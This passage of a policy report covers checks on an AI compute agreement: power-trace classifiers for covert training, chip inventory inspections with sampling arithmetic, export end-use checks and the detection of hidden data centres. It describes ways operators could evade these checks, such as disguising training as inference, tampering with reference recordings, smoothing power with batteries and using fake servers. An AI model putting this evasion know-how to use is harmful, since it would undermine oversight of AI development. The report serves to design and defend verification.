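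Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that it would probably be difficult to recognize workloads from power use if a state were trying to cheat, though easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Researchers have since tested this both with honest operators and with operators who disguise training.

#### Sensors on and beside the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors already built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, taking readings once per second, and built a program to recognize training from this data. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. They also disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. On disguises that were not in its training data, the program's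 accuracy averaged 92 percent but fell to 43 percent for the hardest one.

An operator who controls the chip's software could more simply send the inspectors a recording of old inference readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-proof hardware prevents this, but current chips do not have it.

Inspectors can avoid the problem by using their own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

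The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. That disguise hid brief updates to a small add-on for the model among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looked for the short dip in power when the chip updates its weights raised detection to at least 98 percent. Even a cheater who escaped detection would have lost speed, because the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

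These classifiers depend on someone anticipating the right disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This resembles the temporary access that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds.

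It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is excellent for one chip, but monitoring 10,000 chips at that rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a stricter rule or a way to combine the alarms.

The reference recording is a more serious weakness, because the operator runs the chip while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold made one form of hidden training invisible, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. The tests used a very small model, and no operator adjusted the disguises in response to the detector.

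#### One meter for the building

Inspectors would need a probe inside the server for every chip they wanted to watch this closely. A meter on the building's power supply is far less intrusive, but it blends the signals of thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and wrote a program that follows the training rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When no one tried to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed only two readings a second.

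Of the eight simulated disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work done in each training step regularly evaded the program. The best version hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows. But a large training run lasts weeks, and when the program combined the evidence from a whole day, it caught 87 percent of the disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In a small experiment, the irregular steps also meant that the disguised run needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

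These numbers are encouraging for such a simple instrument, but they come from simulated data centers. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real power traces. Real inference may be more regular than they assumed, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight, and the program would then raise false alarms. The program also detects only a rhythm in power use, so if an agreement permitted small training runs, it would detect those too and could not reliably measure their size.

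A cheater could also smooth the signal with batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each burst of calculation. Some data centers may install such batteries for innocent reasons, because the power swings of a large training run can disturb the grid. Inspectors could place a second meter between the batteries and the chips, but if the batteries were inside the racks, the meter would have to be there too. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on a real training run across many chips, but do not yet have the equipment.

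## What could inspectors establish on site?

Inspectors inside a data center could examine the chips themselves, which satellite images and power meters don't show. They could count the chips, confirm that they are the declared models, and leave seals and cameras to record whether anyone moves the chips.

### A visit, step by step

A site that declares 10,000 H100s, with eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, should hold 1,250 servers in 313 racks.

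*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes on-site checks for American export controls that would also suit a treaty. The operator first sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will escort them. The inspectors should draw a random sample from the inventory and reveal it only once they are in the data hall.

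Inspectors could compare the building with its plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, both during construction and afterward, partly to rule out secret rooms. As Baker describes it, its inspectors mostly look around and measure lengths, though they sometimes bring equipment that can detect alterations to a room or other rooms underground. A hall full of chips needs thick power cables and wide cooling pipes, so inspectors could also follow these and ask about any that disappear into a wall.

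Next the inspectors count the racks, which might take an hour or two at this site. Colleagues watch the exits while they count, because staff could otherwise wheel undeclared servers out of a room before the inspectors reached it.

They then check serial numbers in two ways. They choose chips from the inventory and ask to see them, to find out whether any are missing. They also choose racks in the hall and look up the serial number of every chip there in the inventory, to find any that are undeclared. A site with all 10,000 declared chips and 2,000 extra ones would pass the first check, and only the second could reveal the extras.

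A correct label doesn't prove that there is a working chip behind it, so inspectors also have to shut down and open some servers, which can interrupt a job running on many others. In a cost estimate, Baker assumed that examining one chip would interrupt 100. At that rate, examining 300 chips would cause 30,000 interruptions at a site with 10,000 chips. The IAEA has a similar problem with containers of nuclear material, and solves it by measuring many containers roughly and a smaller random sample precisely. Inspectors at a data center could read several hundred labels and open a few dozen servers. They could also have a running chip sign a random number with its built-in key, though a determined state might be able to forge the signature.

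Before leaving, the inspectors put seals on the racks so that their count stays valid. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the door, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Seals work best on racks that are switched off, because technicians have to get into working ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, nearly one a week, and each would break a seal.

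Cameras can watch the racks during these repairs. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded. They also recommend that each camera have a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that inspectors can confirm where the footage came from. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, they suggest combining the cameras with laser scanners, as a nuclear safeguard already does, so that a cheater would have to fool both. The IAEA's own tamper-proof cameras are not for sale. The best commercial substitute Avellar and Grunewald found has a certificate, but they could not confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and place.

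Inspectors could use a power meter to help detect fake servers. They could ask the operator to run every chip at full load for a few minutes. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100s and their servers would draw up to 14.5 megawatts, so if a fifth of the servers were empty cases, the meter would show at most about 11.6 megawatts. The operator could make up the difference with electric heaters, but inspectors would notice those when they opened the servers.

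Finally, the inspectors have to return with little warning. The IAEA visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material at a site into a weapon, and adds visits at random times. Its standard minimum notice is 24 hours, but states that have accepted its stronger rules allow some inspections with two hours' notice or less, which is too little time to reinstall 1,250 missing servers.

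If inspectors visited a data center at random times, averaging one visit a month, they would have about a 96 percent chance of visiting at least once during a 100-day training run. If they averaged one visit every three months, the chance would fall to about 67 percent.

### How many chips would they have to check?

Suppose a fraction *d* of the declared chips is missing. A single random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The probability of discovering at least one gap is therefore:

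*1 − (1 − d)ⁿ*

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a gap.

| Share missing | Missing chips at a site of 10,000 | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 500 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed at small sites. If 10 chips are missing from a site of 1,000, about 260 checks are enough.

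The number of missing chips would matter more than the percentage. If 10,000 were missing from the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese customers at the end of 2025, inspectors would need 335 checks across the whole stock for a 95 percent chance of discovering that chips were missing. If the same number were missing from the 53 million that the world may have by the end of 2026, they would need about 15,900. To catch a violation within three months, they would have to repeat those checks every quarter, or about 64,000 checks a year. That is a lot of work, but Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories.

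These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that every chip has the same chance of selection, but inspectors might be tempted to save time by checking all 320 chips in ten racks instead of 299 chips scattered around the hall. If the operator has emptied three whole racks, about 1 percent of the total, ten randomly chosen racks have only a 9 percent chance of including one of them.

Inspections must also prevent the operator from explaining away a missing chip by saying, for example, that it left for another site yesterday. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, as nuclear plants do with some materials, so that inspectors have time to see them.

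Some discrepancies will come from legitimate repairs. If the inventory runs a month behind the repairs, then at the replacement rate above, inspectors would find at least one chip that technicians had swapped on about one visit in ten. They would need to ask for the repair record before reporting a violation.

The formula also holds only if inspectors recognize every fake they check. If they miss half of them, they need 598 checks instead of 299, and if they miss all of them, no sample is large enough.

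A sample drawn from a declaration provides no evidence about chips the state left out, even if the result is perfect. If the state hides 50,000 chips elsewhere, *d* is still zero. To find those chips, inspectors would need outside evidence and probably the right to a challenge inspection.

### American checks on exported chips

The United States already inspects some exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, sends officers to confirm that goods are with their declared buyers. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Fifty-four took place before BIS granted a license and 1,786 after shipment. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, so the number of checks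 on AI chips was smaller.

BIS has few people for this work. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. BIS staff also handle licensing, which involved about 30,500 applications in 2025. BIS now wants 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal analysis. If those 40 officers worked in teams of four and each team visited one site a week, they could make about 500 visits a year, enough to visit about 40 data centers monthly.

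Inspectors also need an inventory to sample from, and BIS often has none. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS records show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many the buyer still has at a given site. Only one category of approved foreign data centers has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The Supermicro case shows how a suspect might prepare for a visit. In December 2025, the Commerce Department was due to check on servers that a buyer in Southeast Asia had supposedly kept. Prosecutors allege that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, and another broker had non-working replicas ready. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, reattached them, and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also reports claims that the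 group arranged a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases for data center space. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

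Someone who read only the labels on such replicas might have found every serial number in place, but plugging in a few of the servers would have exposed them as fakes. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works, examining labels for tampering, and checking escorts' credentials against the names sent in advance.

They also propose ways to check more chips with fewer staff. One is a video walkthrough, in which employees carry a camera through the data center while an auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. They consider this less effective than a visit because an operator could stage or fake the video.

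Alternatively, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centers already replace broken chips, but that depends on how widely BIS spreads its requests. Recalling 299 chips from a single site of 10,000 would remove more than six times as many as the site usually replaces in a year. Recalling 335 from a stock of 1.12 million would add only about 7 percent to the usual yearly replacements, so the method is better suited to checking a whole country than a single site. Washington and Beijing would also need to send the chips somewhere other than each other's embassies.

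### What a visit cannot show

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether the chips are training a model or running one, or whether a training run ended last week. They could ask for the activity logs that Wasil and colleagues mention, but the operator controls the software that writes them. Even an honest operator might not know what its customers are doing with rented chips.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) explains why inspecting AI is harder than inspecting for chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it establishes a violation, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Interviews with staff might help, but Baker and colleagues note that these work only if accomplices cannot lie undetected. Verifying compliance with rules on chip use would therefore take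 more than a site visit.

This limitation also affects who could do the job. An inspectorate doesn't need senior machine-learning engineers to count racks and read serial numbers, but it would need them if it also had to judge what the chips were doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about recruitment, because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

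### Precedents from arms control

American and Soviet inspectors used similarly simple methods. They mostly counted and measured items under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and under the later START I and New START treaties on long-range weapons. Baker reports that these treaties set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. The inspectors went only to declared facilities and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence.

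A quota that low would seriously limit AI inspections. Suppose a state declares 100 data centers and its rival can visit 20 a year, chosen at random. A site with missing chips has a 20 percent chance of a visit in a given year, and only about a 5 percent chance during a 100-day training run. Checking 299 chips per visit instead of 59 would make little difference at sites the inspectors never visited. The parties could negotiate a higher quota or move the chips into fewer buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the move and initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, which would make quotas unnecessary.

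The INF Treaty also had resident inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker writes that the inspectors stayed outside the factory itself. A monitored fence forced anything large enough to contain a banned missile through a few gates, where inspectors could measure it or, if necessary, X-ray it.

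Chips would be harder to monitor this way. A missile needs a very large vehicle, but a server fits in an ordinary car and a single chip fits in a backpack. Gate inspectors would notice if someone removed 313 racks, but they could miss a few chips a day unless they searched every bag. Inspecting gates is also costly, since twenty sites with 30 inspectors each would need 600 people. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

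The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. In 2019 and 2020, it checked about 25,000 seals a year, enough to put one on every rack at 80 sites with 10,000 H100s each. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, or very roughly $50,000 per inspection. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since monthly visits to one of these sites would cost about $600,000 a year at that rate, while the chips inside would have cost around $310 million at 2025 prices.

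An agreement between only the United States and China might not use an international agency. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms from two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other. American and Chinese officials might therefore inspect each other's data centers in person.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

Companies would fear that inspections could expose their model weights, code and data center designs. Armed forces would also fear revealing what they use AI for and where. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their draft. In the talks that led to the first US-Soviet nuclear limits in 1972, the Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, and the two sides settled for monitoring by satellite. By 1987, the Soviet Union had accepted American inspectors at the gates of a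 missile factory.

Fairly mundane procedures made such visits tolerable. Under START I, the host escorted the inspectors everywhere and controlled their travel. It also supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest for hidden recorders. The inspectors could test the equipment against known standards to check that the host had not sabotaged it.

The two sides could agree in advance on a route through the data center that passes the racks but avoids offices and control rooms. The host could cover screens, whiteboards and network diagrams. Inspectors could leave their phones outside and use a simple camera that stays in a sealed bag at the site between visits. For more complicated instruments, they could bring two identical copies and let the host choose one to take apart.

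The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has formal rules for protecting sensitive information during inspections, known as managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. About 100 international inspectors enforce the convention. They have rehearsed challenge inspections, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a host that is concealing a violation.

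Choosing rooms at random would suit a large data center, but inspectors could miss a room that the host has emptied. If they can enter 10 of 40 rooms and one has been emptied, they have only a 25 percent chance of choosing it. Covers are a smaller problem. The host can cover screens without hiding anything inspectors need, but covering a rack prevents them from counting what is in it.

*Article X*, a draft clause on challenge inspections from If Anyone Builds It, would require both the accusing state and the host to approve the inspection team. The host could then exclude suspected spies, but it could also delay the visit if the parties had not agreed on a list of names beforehand.

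Baker argues that states accepted inspectors close to nuclear secrets and could do the same for AI. The comparison is encouraging for counting and sealing, which require no connection to the machines, but weaker for checks on running chips. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a chip's power cables could distinguish training from inference, so a rival's inspector who secretly attached one could learn the same about a military system. Having a chip sign a random number requires a data connection, which a security officer would be even less willing to allow. The host's technician could make the connection, using a device that both sides had examined and that never left the building. For a military site, the parties might have to settle for counting the racks and checking the labels, and accept a greater risk of fakes.

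## How much computing power could stay hidden?

To find a site that a state left off its declaration, the other parties would have to combine satellite images, electricity data and chip accounts with information from people who know it exists. The smallest detectable site is the smallest one they would probably find.

### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to work out where detection fails. They considered sites of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents and looked for anything that would still distinguish each from ordinary buildings.

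If the owner makes no effort to hide, outsiders would probably find most sites with 10,000 chips, mainly because of the cooling equipment. Sites with 1,000 chips are much harder to detect, and a site with 100 shows no identifying signs from outside. Smaller sites also leave fewer records, since they employ fewer people and attract less publicity.

Other intelligence methods probably don't change this much. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side in centimeter detail, but they show only its exterior. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the network inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

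Concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their only firm upper limit on the size of a hidden site is the number of untraced chips. Roughly a million were untraced at the end of 2025, so that limit rules out very little.

They acknowledge that their analysis relies on Clymer's classifier and does not investigate concealment thoroughly. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. But IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that these agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that the capability is not yet mature.

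### How far the published estimates disagree

Scher and colleagues sound more optimistic. In the notes to their draft treaty, they write that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had judged that a state could probably hide 5,000-chip clusters, each drawing about 6 megawatts, if it could get the chips.

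These numbers, both from reports with Aaron Scher as first author, are compatible because 5,000 is below 10,000. Some of the apparent conflict with Koopmanschap and Barten comes from different standards of proof. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably find a site of 10,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Both claims would be true if, for example, the services had an 80 percent chance of finding such a site.

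The estimates also make different assumptions about the host government. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI sites probably don't exist today, so they mostly consider sites that companies built without trying to hide them. They also expect governments to search their own territory using sales records, reporting laws and the police. With that help, they schedule all clusters above 1,000 chips to be monitored within 10 days and all those above 100 within 100 days. A foreign intelligence service would have almost no chance of finding a 100-chip cluster by satellite. If the host government is hiding the chips, Koopmanschap and Barten's more pessimistic range is the better guide.

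Scher and Thiergart worry about how much computing power a state could hide across many sites. A state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips in one place, but might manage it by splitting them among 20 sites of 5,000. They expect distributed training, in which several sites share one training run, to improve enough that a state could use those 20 sites as if they were one. They suppose, for illustration, that this would cost 30 percent more, which a state might well accept.

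Even if governments could trace nearly all chips, the remainder could still be large. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that a joint American and Chinese effort could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world's stock reaches the equivalent of 53 million H100s by the end of 2026, the other 1.5 percent would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 80 sites of 10,000 each. A follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

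The sources don't settle whether a determined state could hide a single site of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues lean toward no, Koopmanschap and Barten think it might be possible, and neither group has a test to support its view.

### Adding the methods together

A site stays hidden only if every method misses it. If the methods are independent and have chances *p₁*, *p₂*, *p₃* and so on of revealing the site, then:

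*chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …*

Several detection methods can together be likely to find a hidden site even if each would probably miss it. Suppose that satellites, electricity data, chip accounts and human sources each have a 40 percent chance of revealing a particular site within a year, independently of the others. These figures are illustrative, as Koopmanschap and Barten give no probabilities. The chance that all four miss the site is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13 percent, so the chance of discovery is 87 percent.

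The same arithmetic applies to a state that divides its chips among many sites. If each of 20 sites has a 5 percent chance of discovery, outsiders have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If they found one, they would have proof of a violation but would have located only 5,000 of the 100,000 chips. They would also have leads to the other sites, such as the names of suppliers and the design of the building.

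#### When the methods fail together

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that satellite images and power records are independent. This is reasonable for a company that isn't hiding anything, because a building's appearance has little to do with the utility's records. It is less reasonable for a government that controls both the utility and the staff, because a state careful enough to defeat one method has probably thought about the others.

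The effect can be large. Suppose half of the states that might cheat are careless, and each of the four methods has a 70 percent chance of catching them. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 10 percent chance of catching them. The average is still 40 percent per method, but the combined chance of discovery is 99 percent for the careless states and 34 percent for the careful ones. That averages 67 percent, compared with 87 percent if each method had a 40 percent chance of catching every state. The careful states are also the most likely to run a dangerous project.

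The formula ignores that methods can also help each other, as the newspaper report on Amazon's Mississippi sites helped Epoch AI's analysts. Analysts who have little chance of spotting a disguised building in satellite images of a whole country may have a good chance once an informant names the town.

#### How the odds change with time

If a hidden site has a 20 percent chance of being discovered each year, it has only a 6 percent chance of being discovered within 100 days, but 49 percent within three years and 89 percent within ten. Wasil and colleagues want violations detected before the violator gains a meaningful lead, and by that standard discovery after three years may be worth little.

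Small sites are harder to notice, but they also need more time. A training run that uses 10,000 H100s for 100 days would take nearly three years with 1,000. Choosing the smaller site therefore reduces a state's risk of discovery only if the daily chance of discovery there is less than a tenth of the larger site's. The extra time no longer offers protection if much smaller training runs are dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days using fast 8-bit arithmetic. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent a year, it is less than 1 percent over those 12 days.

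The chance of discovery grows over time only if new evidence keeps appearing. Repeated satellite images of the same finished roof add little to the first. Construction, deliveries, repairs and staff turnover create new chances of detection, so a site is most exposed while its owner is building or expanding it. A state that finished its site before the agreement began would avoid much of that risk, unless someone had kept images from the construction period.

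### People who know about the site

Human sources could reveal a cluster even if its cooling plant is too small to give it away. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs could still work if a developer split its training across many small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate how useful 11 methods of international verification are for clusters of different sizes. They consider satellites very useful only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but whistleblower programs very useful even for clusters of 16. They rate interviews and human intelligence as only somewhat useful at every size.

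The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. A data center needs operators, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, many of whom would know enough to raise suspicion. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one will talk that year is 92 percent for a project with 500 such people and 22 percent for a project with 50. Nobody knows the true rate for a secret AI project, and this calculation assumes that people decide independently. They would not, because a government would choose them for their discretion and threaten them all with the same punishment.

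The draft treaty tries to make people more likely to report violations. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report in good faith, along with their families. It would cancel any nondisclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting, let them report anonymously, and require the parties to offer them asylum. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law allowed it to admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The nuclear safeguards agreements contain no such protection for people who inform on their own governments.

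Few people would trust a promise of protection from the government that is hiding the site. Asylum in another country is more credible, but the informant has to get out first, preferably with relatives. So whistleblower programs would probably work much better in the United States than in China, and the United States would have to rely more on its spies. China would have the advantage of watching a country where employees, local officials and reporters talk fairly freely.

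Interviews have a similar weakness. The draft would let American and Chinese officials question each other's researchers, but it would also let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher is unlikely to reveal a state secret with an official from that state in the room. Interviews could still expose contradictions, for instance if two colleagues gave different accounts of where they worked last year.

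Tracking specialists requires less courage from them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. An intelligence service could notice if 50 of them left their jobs and stopped publishing. There is a precedent for monitoring such people. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, partly so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

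This method would be best at detecting an ambitious research project. A state that only wanted to repeat a known training method could use less famous people, and there are many of them. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

### Challenge inspections

Tips, images and power readings can usually show only that a building is suspicious, so someone has to go inside to confirm what it is. Scher and colleagues point out that a large data center is unmistakable from inside, and that even an emptied one would have far more cables and cooling pipes than a warehouse needs.

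The draft agreement requires the host state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal request for a challenge inspection. During those hours, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would make it very difficult to remove the 313 racks of a 10,000-chip cluster unnoticed.

The weak point of inspections is that calling one requires the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other side might treat a veto as evidence of guilt, but the veto would not reveal what was in the building. The parties could reduce this problem by allowing an inspection to go ahead unless most of the council objected.

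The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that draw enough power for 10,000 H100s, and each of the four methods wrongly flags 1 percent of them. At least one method would flag about 79 innocent buildings, and inspecting them all would take about four years. If the parties inspected only buildings flagged by at least two methods, they would waste about one visit. But under the 40 percent assumption, their chance of flagging the real site would fall from 87 to 52 percent.

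Routine visits could ease the shortage. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center. If the agreement listed all large users of electricity and opened them to inspection, a visit would not imply an accusation, and the parties could save the 20 challenges for more unusual cases.

The number 20 has no technical basis. According to War on the Rocks, the figures each side insisted on in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides did not agree on a figure, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also fail to agree on a figure and end up with a treaty that covers only sites that satellites can find.

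### Iraq before 1991

People have been too optimistic about finding hidden sites before. The original nuclear inspections, designed around 1970, concentrated on declared facilities. Baker lists the reasons experts give for this: negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought that most states could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret, and considered wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable.

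Iraq accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret nuclear weapons program, some of it in buildings right next to those inspectors visited. Foreign governments learned how close it had come to building a bomb only after a US-led coalition defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War.

American intelligence watched Iraq closely but still missed most of its nuclear program. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official US study from 1993, found that the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites on the eve of the war. Inspectors later found more than twenty. A target list is not a complete record of what analysts suspected, but differences in definition can't explain so large a gap.

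Baker reports that Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret nuclear facilities under the same inspection system without the inspectors noticing. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. None of these countries got a nuclear weapon, however, so the world usually found out in time or the government gave up.

The stronger rules that followed have had little testing, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon under them. Inspectors acting partly on tips from other governments found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites there, but could not establish exactly what had happened. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. For 2021, it had not finished this evaluation for 60 of the 132 states under the stronger rules.

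Secret AI sites would be harder to find than secret nuclear sites in two respects. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab years later, while chips leave nothing behind once the owner has removed them and the equipment around them. Spies and defectors also have years to expose a nuclear weapons program, but far less time to expose a training run. The United States did better at monitoring Soviet and Russian missiles, and Baker tentatively judges its methods adequate. But developing a new AI model doesn't require anything like a missile's flight tests, which other countries can observe.

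Intelligence agencies can also report weapons programs that don't exist. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission reported that nearly all of the prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. After missing a real program in the 1980s, analysts had become too ready to believe in one that no longer existed. An AI agreement would need inspectors who could detect violations and also clear those wrongly suspected of them.

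### A combined estimate

The evidence is too limited to give percentages, so the table describes the chances of detection in words. "Likely" means better than even odds that outsiders would find the site within about a year. The last column assumes a capable government is hiding the site on its own territory.

| Size in H100-equivalents | The owner doesn't hide it | A state hides it |
|---|---|---|
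| 100,000 | Almost certain, from satellite images alone | Likely, especially during construction, but not certain |
| 10,000 | Likely, from cooling equipment and power use | Roughly even odds at best, and dependent on human sources |
| 1,000 | Uncertain, with sales records more useful than images | Unlikely unless somebody talks |
| 100 | Unlikely without help from the host government | Very unlikely |

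The smallest detectable site is therefore about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, and probably several tens of thousands if a state is. The Iraqi case is the main reason not to set the second figure lower, since it involved a much poorer country than China and a program with many large buildings.

A state could also spread its chips across several sites, which would not make them easier to find. The total it could hide therefore depends mostly on how many chips it can obtain without the other parties noticing. If it has diverted 200,000 chips, it could put 10,000 at each of 20 sites, and outsiders might find only some of the sites.

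Better chips will change these figures. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years if its owner kept replacing the chips. If the parties tracked all new production, the owner would have to keep the old chips, and the smallest detectable site would have about as much computing power as it does today.

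## Which limits on hardware could be checked?

The easiest hardware limits to check are those that require an activity to stop altogether, because one running data hall or one newly made chip is enough to prove a violation. Limits that allow a certain amount are harder to check because the parties have to measure the amount, and a cheater can go undetected by exceeding the limit by less than the measurement error.

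The table ranks six limits from easiest to hardest to check. The estimates are rough, and those for declared sites leave out any hardware a state hides elsewhere, which could be tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at a single site.

| Limit | Access it requires | Breach that could go unnoticed | For about how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the chips at declared sites | Meters and seals at each site | Under 100 H100-equivalents in a 10-megawatt hall | Hours or days |
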